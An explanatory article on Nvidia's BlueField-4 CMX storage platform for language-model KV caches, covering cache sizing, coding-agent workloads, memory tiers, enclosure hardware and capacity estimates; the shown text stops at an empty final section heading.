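# Nvidia's BlueField-4 Inference Context Memory Storage Platform (CMX)

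## What did Nvidia announce, and what is context memory?

Nvidia announced the Inference Context Memory Storage Platform on 5 January 2026 at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, and renamed it CMX in March 2026. The platform is a shared store of flash drives for data centres that run large language models. It holds only the KV cache, which is the intermediate results that a model has computed for the text of a conversation or task and will need again if the conversation continues. In its press release, Nvidia (2026) aimed the platform at operators of AI agents and other systems that work with very long texts, and claimed up to five times the speed and power efficiency of traditional storage.

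In a keynote transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the KV cache "the working memory of the AI". He said it used to fit in the memory of the GPU, the graphics processor that runs the model, but no longer does because conversations, models and user numbers are growing. A company can move the cache to its ordinary storage system, but the network to that system becomes too slow when many AIs run at once. Nvidia therefore put a dedicated store close to the GPUs, with room for an additional 16 terabytes per GPU. Huang said AI labs and cloud providers suffer most from the current network traffic. RTÉ's *Nvidia CEO Huang says next generation of chips in full production* (2026) described the aim as snappier responses to long questions and conversations.

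### One request, step by step

Suppose someone pastes a letter into a chatbot and asks what it means. The software first splits the text into tokens, short pieces that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. A language model takes in and produces tokens, and the industry measures its output in them. Suppose the letter and question total 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, and the answer is 200 tokens.

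The model handles the request in two phases. In prefill it processes all 1,000 input tokens together and produces the first token of the answer. In decode it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

Both phases depend on attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. A large model has dozens of attention layers, and each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to score each one, then adds up their values in proportion to those scores. Because a token never attends to later ones, its key and value stay the same as the text grows, so the model can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of systems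 that manage this cache, describes how prefill writes the keys and values of the whole prompt, and how each decode step reads the entire cache and appends one new key-value pair per layer.

Without the cache, the model would have to work through the entire text again for every token of the answer: 1,000 tokens to get the first, 1,001 to get the second, and so on up to 1,199. For a prompt of $S$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens this adds up to

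$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(S+t)=TS+\frac{T(T-1)}{2},$$

or 219,900 tokens in the example. With the cache, the model processes the prompt once and then 199 tokens of its own answer (the last one has no successor), which makes 1,199. That is about 183 times fewer. The earlier tokens still cost something at every step, though. Li and colleagues use the same sum to count how many cached positions the GPU reads during decode, so what the cache does is replace computing with reading.

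The time to first token is how long the user waits for the answer to begin. *Crossflow* (2026), a paper on running models for agents, includes in this time the delay before the system admits the request, the queue for prefill, prefill itself, and any transfer of the KV cache to another machine for decoding. After that, the speed of decode determines how quickly the answer appears.

The user then asks a follow-up question of 30 tokens. The application sends the whole conversation again, 1,230 tokens, because the model retains nothing between requests. If the KV cache from the first exchange still exists, prefill only has to process the new tokens. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls this an append prefill. If the system has deleted the cache to make room for other users, the model has to process all 1,230 tokens. The difference hardly matters at this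 length, but it matters a good deal when the history is a hundred times longer.

### Agents

AI agents routinely build up histories of that length. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and a software tool carries it out. The program then adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model has to work from, and runs the model again. This continues until the model returns a final answer, after which the user may set another task in the same session.

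For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 such sessions from 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. Each user request led to an average of 8.8 model runs and 10.8 tool calls. The median run used about 119,000 tokens of cached history, added 875 new tokens and produced 214. A typical run therefore has to process less than one per cent of its input if the cache is intact, but the GPU has to prefill all of it, some 120,000 tokens, if the cache is lost. The developers were mostly building and testing research software, and other users may well have shorter sessions, but the high proportion of cached input explains why agents feature so heavily in Nvidia's case for the platform.

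The cache is idle between runs. A tool may take minutes to finish, and a person may take much longer to read the answer and think about the next instruction. During that time, the system has to either store the cache somewhere or discard it.

### Where a cache can wait

A GPU works fastest with data held in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The Rubin GPU, the generation Nvidia designed the platform for, has 288 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 19.2 terabytes per second, according to a November technical post by Nvidia (2026). Elmeleegy (2026) explains in *More Performance From Every Byte* that the KV caches of all current users compete for this space with the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training.

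The next place is host memory, the working memory of the server's central processor (CPU). It costs less than HBM, and there is usually more of it, but data takes longer to reach the GPU from there. Beyond it come solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data in flash chips. They hold terabytes and keep their contents without power, but they are far slower. A Rubin GPU could in theory read its entire 288 gigabytes of HBM in 15 milliseconds, while an SSD that delivers 10 gigabytes per second would need about 29 seconds to read the same amount. Decode reads the whole cache for every token, so it cannot run at a useful speed from one such drive. A cache on flash normally has to be moved back to faster memory before decode can use it.

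Many servers already contain SSDs, but the January platform's drives serve a whole pod, so one server can use context that another computed. A pod is Nvidia's term for a group of racks of GPUs, networking and storage that an operator installs and runs as one unit. RTÉ reported that the pods Huang showed at CES contained more than 1,000 Rubin chips. BlueField-4, Nvidia's data processing unit (DPU), controls the drives. A DPU is a chip that takes over networking, storage and security work from the CPU.

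### What "memory" means here

"Context memory" in the platform's name means only the KV cache, though Nvidia's language can make it sound broader. In the keynote, Huang said that people would like an AI to stay with them for life and remember every conversation, and Nvidia's technical post on the platform describes the KV cache as the long-term memory of agents.

Context memory does not involve learning. A model learns when training changes its weights, and writing to the KV cache doesn't change them. An operator could wipe every drive in the store without changing the model.

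The cache holds keys and values for particular tokens in a particular order. These are useful only to the model that computed them, so the cache can't be used like a database to look up facts. When a chatbot brings up something a user mentioned months ago, it is usually because a program saved a note as plain text and inserted it into the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation, a common method for giving a model access to company documents, also adds text to the prompt. In both cases the model has to run prefill on the inserted text unless a cache already exists for exactly the same sequence of tokens.

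The cache is a bulky by-product of the text. In a 70-billion-parameter model like the one Li and colleagues use as their example, each token takes up roughly 320 kibibytes of keys and values, compared with a few bytes as text. As long as someone keeps the text, the model can produce the cache again by repeating prefill. In its post, Nvidia describes the cache as "derived and recomputable" and leaves records that must last, such as logs and query history, to ordinary storage. If a drive in the context store fails, rebuilding the cache takes time and electricity, but the user need not lose any information. Nvidia can therefore keep fewer copies of the cache and run fewer checks on it than a bank would for its accounts.

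A bigger store also does not by itself lengthen the text that a model can handle, which is a limit of the model itself. Zhu and colleagues found that when coding agents approach this limit, they replace their history with a summary and continue from there. After that, the old cache can be reused only for any opening passage that the old and new texts share. This happened at least once in about one session in ten.

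### From ICMS to CMX, and what STX is

Nvidia renamed the platform CMX on 16 March 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, ten weeks after announcing it. Its first technical post, in January, had shortened the original name to ICMS, and older articles still use that abbreviation. Nvidia has since retitled the post. *CES26* (2026), Nvidia's list of its posts from the show, gives it the CMX name and the March date, but the post's web address still contains the old name. Nvidia's description of the platform's purpose did not change. The meaning of the X is unclear. Nvidia's product page follows "CMX" with the words "context memory storage", while the drive maker Solidigm expands it differently in the title of *Understanding CMX (Context Memory eXtension) in Data Storage for AI*.

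The March press release introduced a second name, STX, which Nvidia (2026) describes as a modular reference architecture. This is a design that other companies can follow when they build storage equipment for AI, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces BlueField-4 STX reference architecture for AI storage systems* (2026) explains. STX covers storage for training and data analysis as well as the KV cache. CMX is the part that handles context, and Nvidia includes it in the first rack-scale implementation of STX. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the STX storage rack is the physical hardware in the data centre that implements CMX.

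STX and CMX are easily confused. VentureBeat's *Nvidia BlueField-4 STX adds a context memory layer to storage* (2026) attributes the layer between GPUs and traditional storage to STX as a whole, though strictly CMX provides it. Nvidia's solution overview of June 2026 also uses "STX" for the version of the BlueField-4 chip that controls the drives. A claim about "STX" can therefore refer to the general design, a rack or a processor, and only some of those claims concern the KV cache. In March, Nvidia expected its partners to offer STX-based systems in the second half of 2026.

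## Why do long contexts and agents run out of GPU memory?

A model's weights take up the same amount of memory however many users it serves, but the KV cache grows with every token of every conversation. *KVDRIVE* (Lin, Mi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cache can easily become larger than the model.

### How large the cache gets

For standard attention, five numbers determine how much memory each token takes:

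$$\text{bytes per token}=2\times\text{layers}\times\text{KV heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per value}$$

The 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each KV head has its own key and value for every token. Each key or value is a list of numbers, and the head dimension is the length of that list. Each number takes 2 bytes in the common 16-bit format and 1 byte in an 8-bit format.

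Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is a common example. It has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, so at 2 bytes per value each token takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. The model already saves memory by having every eight of its 64 query heads share one KV head. If each query head had its own KV head, a token would take 2.6 megabytes.

A million tokens at this rate take 328 GB, more than the 288 GB of memory on a Rubin GPU. Llama 3.1 accepts at most 128,000 tokens at a time, so a million tokens would be about eight full-length conversations. The small version of the model, with 8 billion parameters, also needs a large cache. Lin and colleagues put it at over 16 GB for one full-length conversation, about as much as the model's weights.

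DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but its cache is less than a quarter of the size for the same number of tokens. Each layer compresses the keys and values of all heads into one list of 512 numbers per token and adds 64 numbers that encode the token's position. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, that makes (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token, or 70 GB for a million tokens.

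Newer models have not continued to shrink in every case. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is one of the leading open-weight models of 2026, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FlashOffloading*, calculate its cache from the configuration. It uses the same 576 numbers per layer as DeepSeek-V3 but has 78 layers. In addition, 21 layers store 128 numbers per token for an indexer, a small component that picks out which earlier tokens to attend to. The total is

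$$(78\times576+21\times128)\times2=95{,}232\text{ bytes per token.}$$

The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the same number of layers from Z.ai's configuration file, and counts about 753 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per token | Cache for 119,000 tokens | Cache for 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 131,072 | 15.6 GB | 131 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 327,680 | 39.0 GB | 328 GB |
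| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 70,272 | 8.4 GB | 70 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 95,232 | 11.3 GB | 95 GB |

The column for 119,000 tokens corresponds to the median history that Zhu and colleagues found in coding agents.

GLM-5.2's indexer selects only 2,048 tokens at each decode step, so the GPU reads a small part of a long cache. The GPU still has to hold the whole cache, because the selection changes from one step to the next. LMSYS (2026), which works on software for running language models, found that the output of a model with this kind of sparse attention stopped rising early as more requests ran together, because their caches had filled the GPU's memory.

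### What the weights leave over

The cache can only use the memory that the weights and the current step's intermediate results leave free. Wang and colleagues subtract both from the total and divide by the size of one conversation's cache. If $M$ stands for memory, $\kappa$ for bytes per token and $S$ for the length of a conversation in tokens, the number of conversations that fit is

$$N=\left\lfloor\frac{M_{\text{total}}-M_{\text{weights}}-M_{\text{intermediate}}}{\kappa S}\right\rfloor.$$

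Llama 3.1 70B's weights take up about 141 GB in 16-bit form. Loading them onto one Rubin GPU leaves 147 GB of memory, enough for three agent sessions of 119,000 tokens each.

At 1 byte per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights take 753 GB, so the model needs at least three Rubin GPUs. Eight Rubin GPUs have 2,304 GB in total, which would leave 1,551 GB for the cache, enough for 136 sessions of 119,000 tokens or 16 sessions of a million tokens.

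Those figures are generous because they ignore intermediate results and assume that the eight GPUs keep exactly one copy of everything. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions, describes why the single-copy assumption often fails. One common way of dividing a model can leave a full copy of the cache on every GPU. Another gives each GPU its own private part of the cache, so a session has to return to the GPU that holds its history. In a test of the model MiniMax M3 on four GPUs, sessions could have found 96 per cent of their input in the cache, but they found only 28.8 per cent. A session of 300,000 tokens that landed on the wrong GPU had to be processed again from the beginning.

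Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, ran GLM-5.2 on 32 Huawei Ascend processors, with the weights quantized to 4 bits. They divided the processors into 16 groups, each with 29 GB left for cache during decode. A group could hold fewer than ten requests of 32,000 tokens, and not even one of 512,000. These processors have much less memory than a Rubin GPU, so they run out sooner, but longer requests fill the memory of both in the same way.

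The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, so a moderate difference in GPU memory can make a large difference to the space left for the cache. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs and on eight B200s, which have two-thirds as much memory. The B300s held about 43 million tokens of cache and the B200s 22 million. With 384 agent sessions running on the B300s, 91 per cent of the input was already in GPU memory. On the B200s, the figure was 73 per cent with only 196 sessions, and the system fetched nearly 20 per cent more from host memory. A bigger model can leave no room for the cache. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, don't fit on a whole B200 server.

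Nvidia's next GPU generation, Rubin, does not solve the problem. According to Nvidia, a Rubin GPU has the same 288 GB of memory as the GB300 generation, though the memory is twice as fast. Writing for Nvidia, Elmeleegy argues that more capacity would only help so much, because a GPU has to read the active caches at every step and eventually can't read them fast enough.

A rough calculation supports this. If users expect 160 tokens per second, the speed Nvidia uses to compare its systems, and each step produces one token, a step can last 6.25 milliseconds. In that time, a Rubin GPU can read at most 120 GB of weights and cache, so the rest of its 288 GB would hold data the step doesn't use. Techniques that produce several tokens per step, or read only part of the cache, relax this limit. Elmeleegy's argument also applies only to conversations the model is continuing. A paused conversation's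 cache takes up memory without being read, so it makes sense to move it to cheaper storage like the kind Nvidia wants to sell.

### Long histories and long pauses

Agents fill GPU memory faster than chatbots do, mainly because they keep nearly all of their history during a task. That history is long from the start because it includes the agent's instructions and descriptions of all its tools. According to SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads*, it then grows over tens or hundreds of turns, compared with a handful in a typical chat.

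Zhu and colleagues measured this growth in Claude Code and Codex, counting one run of the model and the tool calls it leads to as a step. The context grew in 99.6 per cent of Claude Code's steps and 96.6 per cent of Codex's. When it grew, the average increase was 1,700 to 1,850 tokens. With GLM-5.2, 1,800 more tokens would add about 170 MB of cache, so a session's cache would reach about 17 GB after a hundred such steps.

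The hundredth run in this example has an input of 180,000 tokens. Each run's input includes the history again, so the hundred inputs total 9.1 million tokens. An operator who never lost the cache would prefill only 180,000 of these, about a fiftieth. That is a strong reason to keep the cache, even when it takes up most of a GPU's memory.

One in ten Claude Code steps used more than 467,000 tokens of cached history, and one in a hundred used more than 918,000. At GLM-5.2's memory use per token, histories of those lengths would occupy 44 GB and 87 GB.

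SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern among its own staff, who routed their coding agents through a program that recorded the requests. Its *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes the 393 Claude Code sessions that the firm selected for its benchmark, in which the median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, reports that the median session had 43 turns and that over 96 per cent of the input was reusable. An earlier selection, documented in SemiAnalysis' *cc-traces-weka-061526* (2026), contains 61,000 requests with 12.6 billion input tokens and 60 million output tokens, or 211 input tokens for each output token.

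The benchmark overrepresents long sessions because SemiAnalysis included only those with at least 20 requests to the model. Zhu and colleagues set no such threshold, and the median session in their data contains a single user instruction. The share of input that a cache can supply is still close in the two collections. SyFI, the group behind the Zhu data, has since expanded its collection to 8,058 sessions, in which 109.2 billion of 114.2 billion input tokens came from the cache.

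Pauses matter as much as length. Zhu and colleagues found that sessions spent 92 per cent of their time waiting for a person, 5 per cent running tools and 3 per cent generating text. Much of the waiting came from a few sessions that people left open for days. The median wait for a person was 1.4 minutes, and one in ten exceeded 20 minutes. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds, but the 4 per cent of calls that took over a minute made up 85 per cent of all tool time.

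The longer an operator keeps the caches of paused sessions, the more space they need compared with the active ones. Zhu and colleagues estimate the ratio as

$$R=\frac{\hat T_{\text{human}}+\hat T_{\text{tool}}}{T_{\text{generation}}},$$

where $T_{\text{generation}}$ is the average time the model spends generating in a step. The other two terms are the average waits for people and tools, counted only up to the moment when the operator deletes the cache. The next table applies their results to the eight Rubin GPUs above, which can hold 136 sessions with GLM-5.2.

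| Cache kept for | Input found in cache | Idle cache per GB of active cache | Active sessions out of 136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 GB | 78 |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 GB | 47 |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 GB | 22 |

If the operator keeps every cache in GPU memory for an hour, paused sessions occupy five-sixths of the space and the GPUs can work on only 22 sessions at once. If it deletes caches after a minute, more sessions can run, but the GPUs must prefill far more text. In the hit-rate calculation, a session keeps its entire history if it resumes in time and loses all of it otherwise. Real systems delete caches less predictably, so these percentages illustrate the trade-off but would differ in practice.

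### Several agents at once

An agent can also start subagents, which work on narrower tasks with a fresh context. Quilici and colleagues found subagents in 44 per cent of the benchmark's sessions, and those sessions had a median of four each. Half of the subagents finished within 2.3 minutes. Each subagent builds its own cache, often while the main agent waits for the results, so the demand for memory comes in bursts. Badly tuned software may then delete the cache of the main agent's long history to make room for short-lived subagents.

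Agents of the same kind usually share their opening text, because they have the same instructions and tools. One copy of the cache for that text could serve all of them if their GPUs could all reach it. In GLM-5.2, the cache for a 20,000-token opening takes 1.9 GB, so a hundred servers that each keep their own copy use 190 GB, while a store that all of them could reach would use only 1.9 GB.

The SemiAnalysis benchmark cannot measure how much such sharing would save. To protect its staff, the firm replaced the text with codes valid only within one session. It also puts a unique marker at the start of each replayed conversation so that unrelated conversations can't share a cache. The benchmark may therefore underestimate the benefit of a shared store for a provider whose customers all use the same coding agent.

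### From sessions to terabytes

Irawan, Du and colleagues (2026) designed *Gandalf* to reduce the wear on flash drives from constantly storing KV cache. They calculate that coding agents generate between 81 and 240 terabytes of cache per day. The working set, which is the cache that active sessions need at the same time, peaks at 8.6 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 30 Rubin GPUs with no room left for model weights.

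These numbers come from two SemiAnalysis collections of Claude Code sessions and two open-weight models. Anthropic doesn't publish the design of the Claude models used in these sessions, so Irawan and colleagues calculate what other models would have stored for the same traffic. They get 81 and 98 terabytes for Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, and 199 and 240 terabytes for the very large Kimi K3. They don't say which model the 8.6-terabyte peak is for.

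Irawan and colleagues treat each collection as one day of traffic, which is doubtful. Nvidia's *Replaying Agentic Coding Sessions with Weka Traces* identifies the later collection as the 393 sessions of the AgentX benchmark. The date in the collection's name, 21 June 2026, is when SemiAnalysis built the file. SemiAnalysis describes the sessions as a selection from a larger collection and does not say they took place within a day. The terabytes are therefore better read as the output of several hundred long sessions than as a real service's daily total.

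The volume seems high even for 393 sessions, at 250 to 610 GB per session. This is largely because both models are hybrids, in which some layers use standard attention and the others use linear attention, which summarises all earlier text in a fixed-size state. To resume from a given point, the system needs a snapshot of that state at exactly that point. One snapshot takes as much space as the standard cache for 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and an agent can produce a new one at every turn. Most are useful at most once, because the next turn replaces them. In a separate test with traffic from Alibaba's cloud, snapshots made up 96 per cent of the data that simple policies wrote to flash.

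An operator would not want to keep all of this. Irawan and colleagues also estimate that the same 393 sessions would send 34 terabytes a day to a flash drive with Qwen3.5-27B and 48 with Kimi K3. They do not explain why these figures are lower than the 98 and 240, though some of the cache may never leave host memory. The codes that SemiAnalysis used also make identical openings look different in each session, so the estimates probably count shared text many times.

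The working set is a better measure of how much storage a system needs. Irawan and colleagues consider 8.6 terabytes too much for host memory, which is true for a single server. Nvidia's Vera CPU, which accompanies the Rubin GPU, supports up to 1.5 terabytes, so six CPUs with the maximum memory could hold it. But the 8.6 terabytes come from a few hundred sessions from one company, and a provider that serves many thousands of agents would need far more.

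### Discard, shrink or move

When a cache no longer fits, an operator can discard some of it and repeat the prefill later, as vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes. Commercial services already do this on a large scale. Anthropic keeps caches for five minutes by default, according to Quilici and colleagues. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues recorded, cache misses began to appear after pauses of about five minutes and were almost universal after pauses of an hour. Across Claude Code and Codex, the services prefilled 5.3 times as many tokens as they would have with a cache that never lost anything.

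The operator can also shrink the cache, for example by storing each value in fewer bits or by choosing a model that caches less data per token. This makes room for more sessions, but paused sessions still take up GPU memory.

The remaining option is to move the cache out of GPU memory while a session is paused. Many systems already move it to host memory. They typically copy everything in the GPU's cache there, so a host store of the same size would add almost no capacity. Quilici and colleagues recommend making the host store 1.5 to 3 times as large as the GPU's cache. When paused sessions outgrow the host store, the cache has to go to flash.

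## What is CMX made of, and where does it sit between GPU memory and ordinary storage?

CMX sits between two existing places to keep KV cache on flash: the SSDs inside each GPU server and the data centre's shared storage system. A server's own drives fill up, and when a session moves to another server, its cache stays on the old one. The shared system has far more room, but it is slower to reach and does a lot of work to protect the data it holds.

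### Nvidia's tiers

In its January post, Nvidia sorts the places an operator can put KV cache into four tiers, G1 to G4, and adds CMX as G3.5. Access time in the table is the delay before data starts to arrive.

| Tier | Hardware | Access time | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | HBM on the GPU | nanoseconds | cache for answers the model is generating now |
| G2 | host memory | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | cache on its way to or from HBM, and overflow |
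| G3 | SSDs in the server or rack | microseconds | cache that a session will probably need again soon |
| G3.5 | CMX, flash that the whole pod reaches over Ethernet | none given | cache that any server may need, ready to move back to G2 or G1 |
| G4 | shared file or object storage | milliseconds | long-inactive cache, logs and results that must last |

Nvidia argues that a new tier is needed because the first three grow with the number of GPUs but remain too small, while G4 is too slow and uses too much power. NAND Research's *NVIDIA STX & CMX* (2026) adds that SSDs tied to individual servers are awkward to manage and hard to scale. CMX is supposed to provide petabytes per pod, though Nvidia would still move the KV caches of long-inactive conversations to G4.

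The table's missing access time for G3.5 is probably not important. An SSD takes roughly 100 microseconds to start a read, and a fast network inside a data centre adds little to that, so CMX's access time should be much closer to G3's than to G4's. With GLM-5.2, the cache for the median coding-agent history of 119,000 tokens takes up 11.3 GB. Transferring it at 25 GB per second takes 0.45 seconds, thousands of times longer than the SSD's initial delay. Loading speed therefore depends mainly on bandwidth, as long as the software requests many pieces of the cache at once.

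### From the GPU server to the drive

When a server needs a saved cache, its BlueField-4 sends a request over Ethernet to a flash enclosure, a box of SSDs in another rack. A BlueField-4 in the enclosure reads the data from the drives and sends it back. Nvidia's solution overview uses the standard storage terms, "initiator" for the requesting side and "target" for the side with the drives.

The GPU servers are the compute trays of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs. According to Nvidia's description of the pod, the rack has 18 trays, so each holds four GPUs. Each tray also has two Vera CPUs, one BlueField-4, and eight separate ConnectX-9 network adapters that carry traffic between GPUs in different racks.

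BlueField-4 can move up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second. If all four GPUs in a tray load cache at once, each gets 200 gigabits (25 GB) per second. Huang gave the same 200-gigabit rate in his CES keynote, but he described it as "east-west" traffic, the industry's term for traffic between GPU servers. The ConnectX-9 adapters handle that traffic, and they provide eight times as much bandwidth per GPU. Nvidia has since described BlueField-4's 800 gigabits as the tray's "north-south" path, which connects the tray to users, external storage and other services. Each tray has only one BlueField-4, so CMX presumably has to share the 800 gigabits with the rest of that traffic.

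Lockwood, a storage engineer who collects public information about CMX, also places the enclosures on the north-south network. He puts them before the point where the network narrows towards the rest of the data centre, so every GPU server can reach them at full speed. Lockwood works for VAST Data, which sells software for CMX, but says he has no inside knowledge of the platform.

The network is Spectrum-X, Nvidia's version of Ethernet for AI data centres, which supports remote direct memory access (RDMA). Normally, when a server receives data, its CPU has to process the incoming packets and copy their contents to the program that asked for them. With RDMA, the CPU only sets up the transfer and grants access to an area of memory, and the network adapters then move the data between the two machines' memories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches BlueField-4 STX storage architecture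 for agentic AI at GTC 2026* (2026), cache in host memory or on ordinary SSDs has to pass through the host CPU, which can leave the GPU waiting, and STX avoids this.

RDMA slows down badly when the network drops packets, and ordinary Ethernet drops them when its switches are overloaded. Spectrum-X tries to prevent this by slowing senders before queues overflow and by spreading traffic across several routes. On its product page, Nvidia calls the result "lossless" and says it shortens the slowest transfers. Those transfers matter a lot here because a GPU may have to wait for the last missing piece of a cache.

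CMX uses NVMe over Fabrics for the requests, a standard that lets a computer use an SSD in another machine much as if it were its own. Nvidia also mentions the standard's key-value extensions, which let a program ask for data by a label, called a key, instead of by its position on the drive. These keys are unrelated to the keys that attention computes, although Nvidia uses "KV" for both in its documents.

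### The enclosures

Server manufacturers Supermicro and Quanta showed CMX enclosures at Nvidia's GTC conference in March. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes them as two BlueField-4 chips, 24 SSDs "and not much else". They have no separate server CPU because BlueField-4 has its own processor cores. The two products looked identical from the outside, down to the position of the lights, which shows how closely manufacturers follow Nvidia's design.

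BlueField-4 also encrypts the data it moves and checks it for errors. Nvidia says dedicated circuits do both at line rate, the full speed of the network connection, which is up to 800 gigabits per second. Encryption matters mainly because several customers may share the drives. To check for errors, the chip computes a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a short number derived from the data, and recomputes it later to see whether the data has changed.

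Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis review of the March announcements, call CMX "just another re-brand" of storage servers attached to compute servers, with BlueField in place of simpler network adapters. Lockwood calls it plain distributed block storage, a pool of drives that many machines use over a network. These are fair descriptions of the hardware, since the drives and protocols are standard and Nvidia advertises CMX's compatibility with existing storage. More unusually, Nvidia leaves out the protection that storage systems normally give their data.

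### Two chips called BlueField-4

Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about which CPU BlueField-4 contains. The January post describes a 64-core Grace CPU, but the later STX documents describe a Vera CPU, the newer design.

BlueField-4 is correctly described as having either a Grace or a Vera CPU, because Nvidia now makes two versions. At first, Nvidia seems to have planned one chip for both ends of the connection. An earlier Chinese-language datasheet lists a "self-hosted storage controller" as a variant of the 64-core chip, with more but slower lanes for connecting drives. In its March press release, Nvidia announced a "new, storage-optimized" BlueField-4 that combines a Vera CPU with ConnectX-9. The June datasheet lists two separate products, the BlueField-4 DPU, which still has the Grace CPU, and the BlueField-4 STX storage processor, which has Vera.

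| | BlueField-4 DPU | BlueField-4 STX storage processor |
|---|---|---|
| Place in CMX | GPU servers | flash enclosures |
| Task | requests cache | controls the SSDs |
| CPU | Grace, 64 cores | Vera |
| ConnectX-9 network chips | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | up to 128 GB | two replaceable modules |

Patel and colleagues report the numbers of network chips and the memory modules in the STX version. A full Vera CPU has 88 cores and can read its memory at up to 1.2 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's storage benchmarks for the chip.

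The change has confused people who write about the product. Tom's Hardware's March article on the pod says the BlueField-4 behind the STX rack has a 64-core Grace CPU. Lockwood lists 64 cores and 128 GB of memory for the enclosures shown at GTC, which are the figures for the Grace version. Either those display units were not final or he relied on the January specifications. Lockwood's *Vera BlueField-4 STX* dates the brand name in its title to 31 May, about two and a half months after the chip was announced.

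### Where it stands in the pod

The full Vera Rubin pod has 40 racks. Sixteen are NVL72 racks, which hold the pod's 1,152 Rubin GPUs. The other 24 are Vera CPU racks, racks of Groq processors that speed up decode, networking racks, and the STX racks that house CMX. Nvidia's description of the pod doesn't include the number of STX racks.

According to Patel and colleagues, an STX rack contains 16 enclosures that together hold 32 Vera CPUs and 64 ConnectX-9 chips. Copper cables at the back connect the enclosures to Ethernet switches in the middle of the rack. Optical links run from the front of the switches to the rest of the pod.

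The drives sit in a separate rack from the GPUs. Lockwood notes that the NVL72 has neither the space nor the power for the enclosures. In the keynote, Huang first described the context memory as "right in the rack", but he then pointed to a separate rack in the row.

### The 16 terabytes per GPU

In his keynote, Huang said that each storage unit contained four BlueFields, each with 150 terabytes of context memory behind it. He said that dividing the total among the GPUs would give each one "an additional 16 terabytes", compared with about one terabyte per GPU inside the server (Rev transcript, at about 1:39:00).

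Huang's figure of one terabyte per GPU only fits if a GPU is a whole Rubin package, which contains two large pieces of silicon. A Vera CPU supports up to 1.5 terabytes of memory and serves two packages, so each package has up to 750 GB of host memory and 288 GB of HBM, or up to 1.04 terabytes in all. His meaning is not obvious because Nvidia for a time counted each piece of silicon as a GPU, and he referred to the rack as having 144 GPUs in the same passage.

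On that basis, CMX would provide

$$72\times16\text{ TB}=1{,}152\text{ TB}$$

for each NVL72 rack, and

$$1{,}152\times16\text{ TB}=18{,}432\text{ TB}$$

for the pod, or 18.4 petabytes. Lockwood arrives at the same total. With GLM-5.2, this would hold the caches of about 1.6 million agent sessions of median length, or 1,400 per GPU. The HBM of eight Rubin GPUs has room for 136 such sessions, or 17 per GPU.

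The enclosures that Huang described would hold 600 terabytes each, so a pod would need 31 of them. Lockwood links them to a product from the manufacturer AIC that has room for 32 drives, and estimates that a pod would need 36 enclosures. But with the 15.36-terabyte drives he assumes, each enclosure would hold 492 terabytes, so a pod would need 38.

Nvidia's March design instead has two BlueField-4 chips and 24 drives per enclosure, so an STX rack of 16 enclosures has 384 drives. The table gives the rack's capacity for three common drive sizes.

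| Drive size | Capacity of one STX rack | Per GPU with one STX rack in the pod | STX racks needed for 16 TB per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.36 TB | 5.9 PB | 5.1 TB | 4 |
| 30.72 TB | 11.8 PB | 10.2 TB | 2 |
| 61.44 TB | 23.6 PB | 20.5 TB | 1 |

Huang's figure is therefore plausible for the March design, but the published specifications do not confirm it. Nvidia promises only "petabytes" per pod in its technical documents, and a single rack would provide that even with the smallest of these drives.

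Larger drives reduce the number of racks needed, but also the bandwidth per terabyte. A ConnectX-9 chip handles 800 gigabits per second, so the 64 chips in an STX rack can move at most 51.2 terabits per second. Giving all 1,152 GPUs 200 gigabits per second at once would take 230.4 terabits per second, which requires five STX racks. With only one, each GPU would get 44 gigabits (5.6 GB) per second, and the 11.3 GB cache would take two seconds to arrive instead of 0.45. One STX rack with large drives would therefore give the pod the capacity Huang promised, but not the speed he promised for every GPU. The GPUs will rarely all load cache at once, so an operator could manage with fewer than five racks.

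### Why CMX does not protect its data

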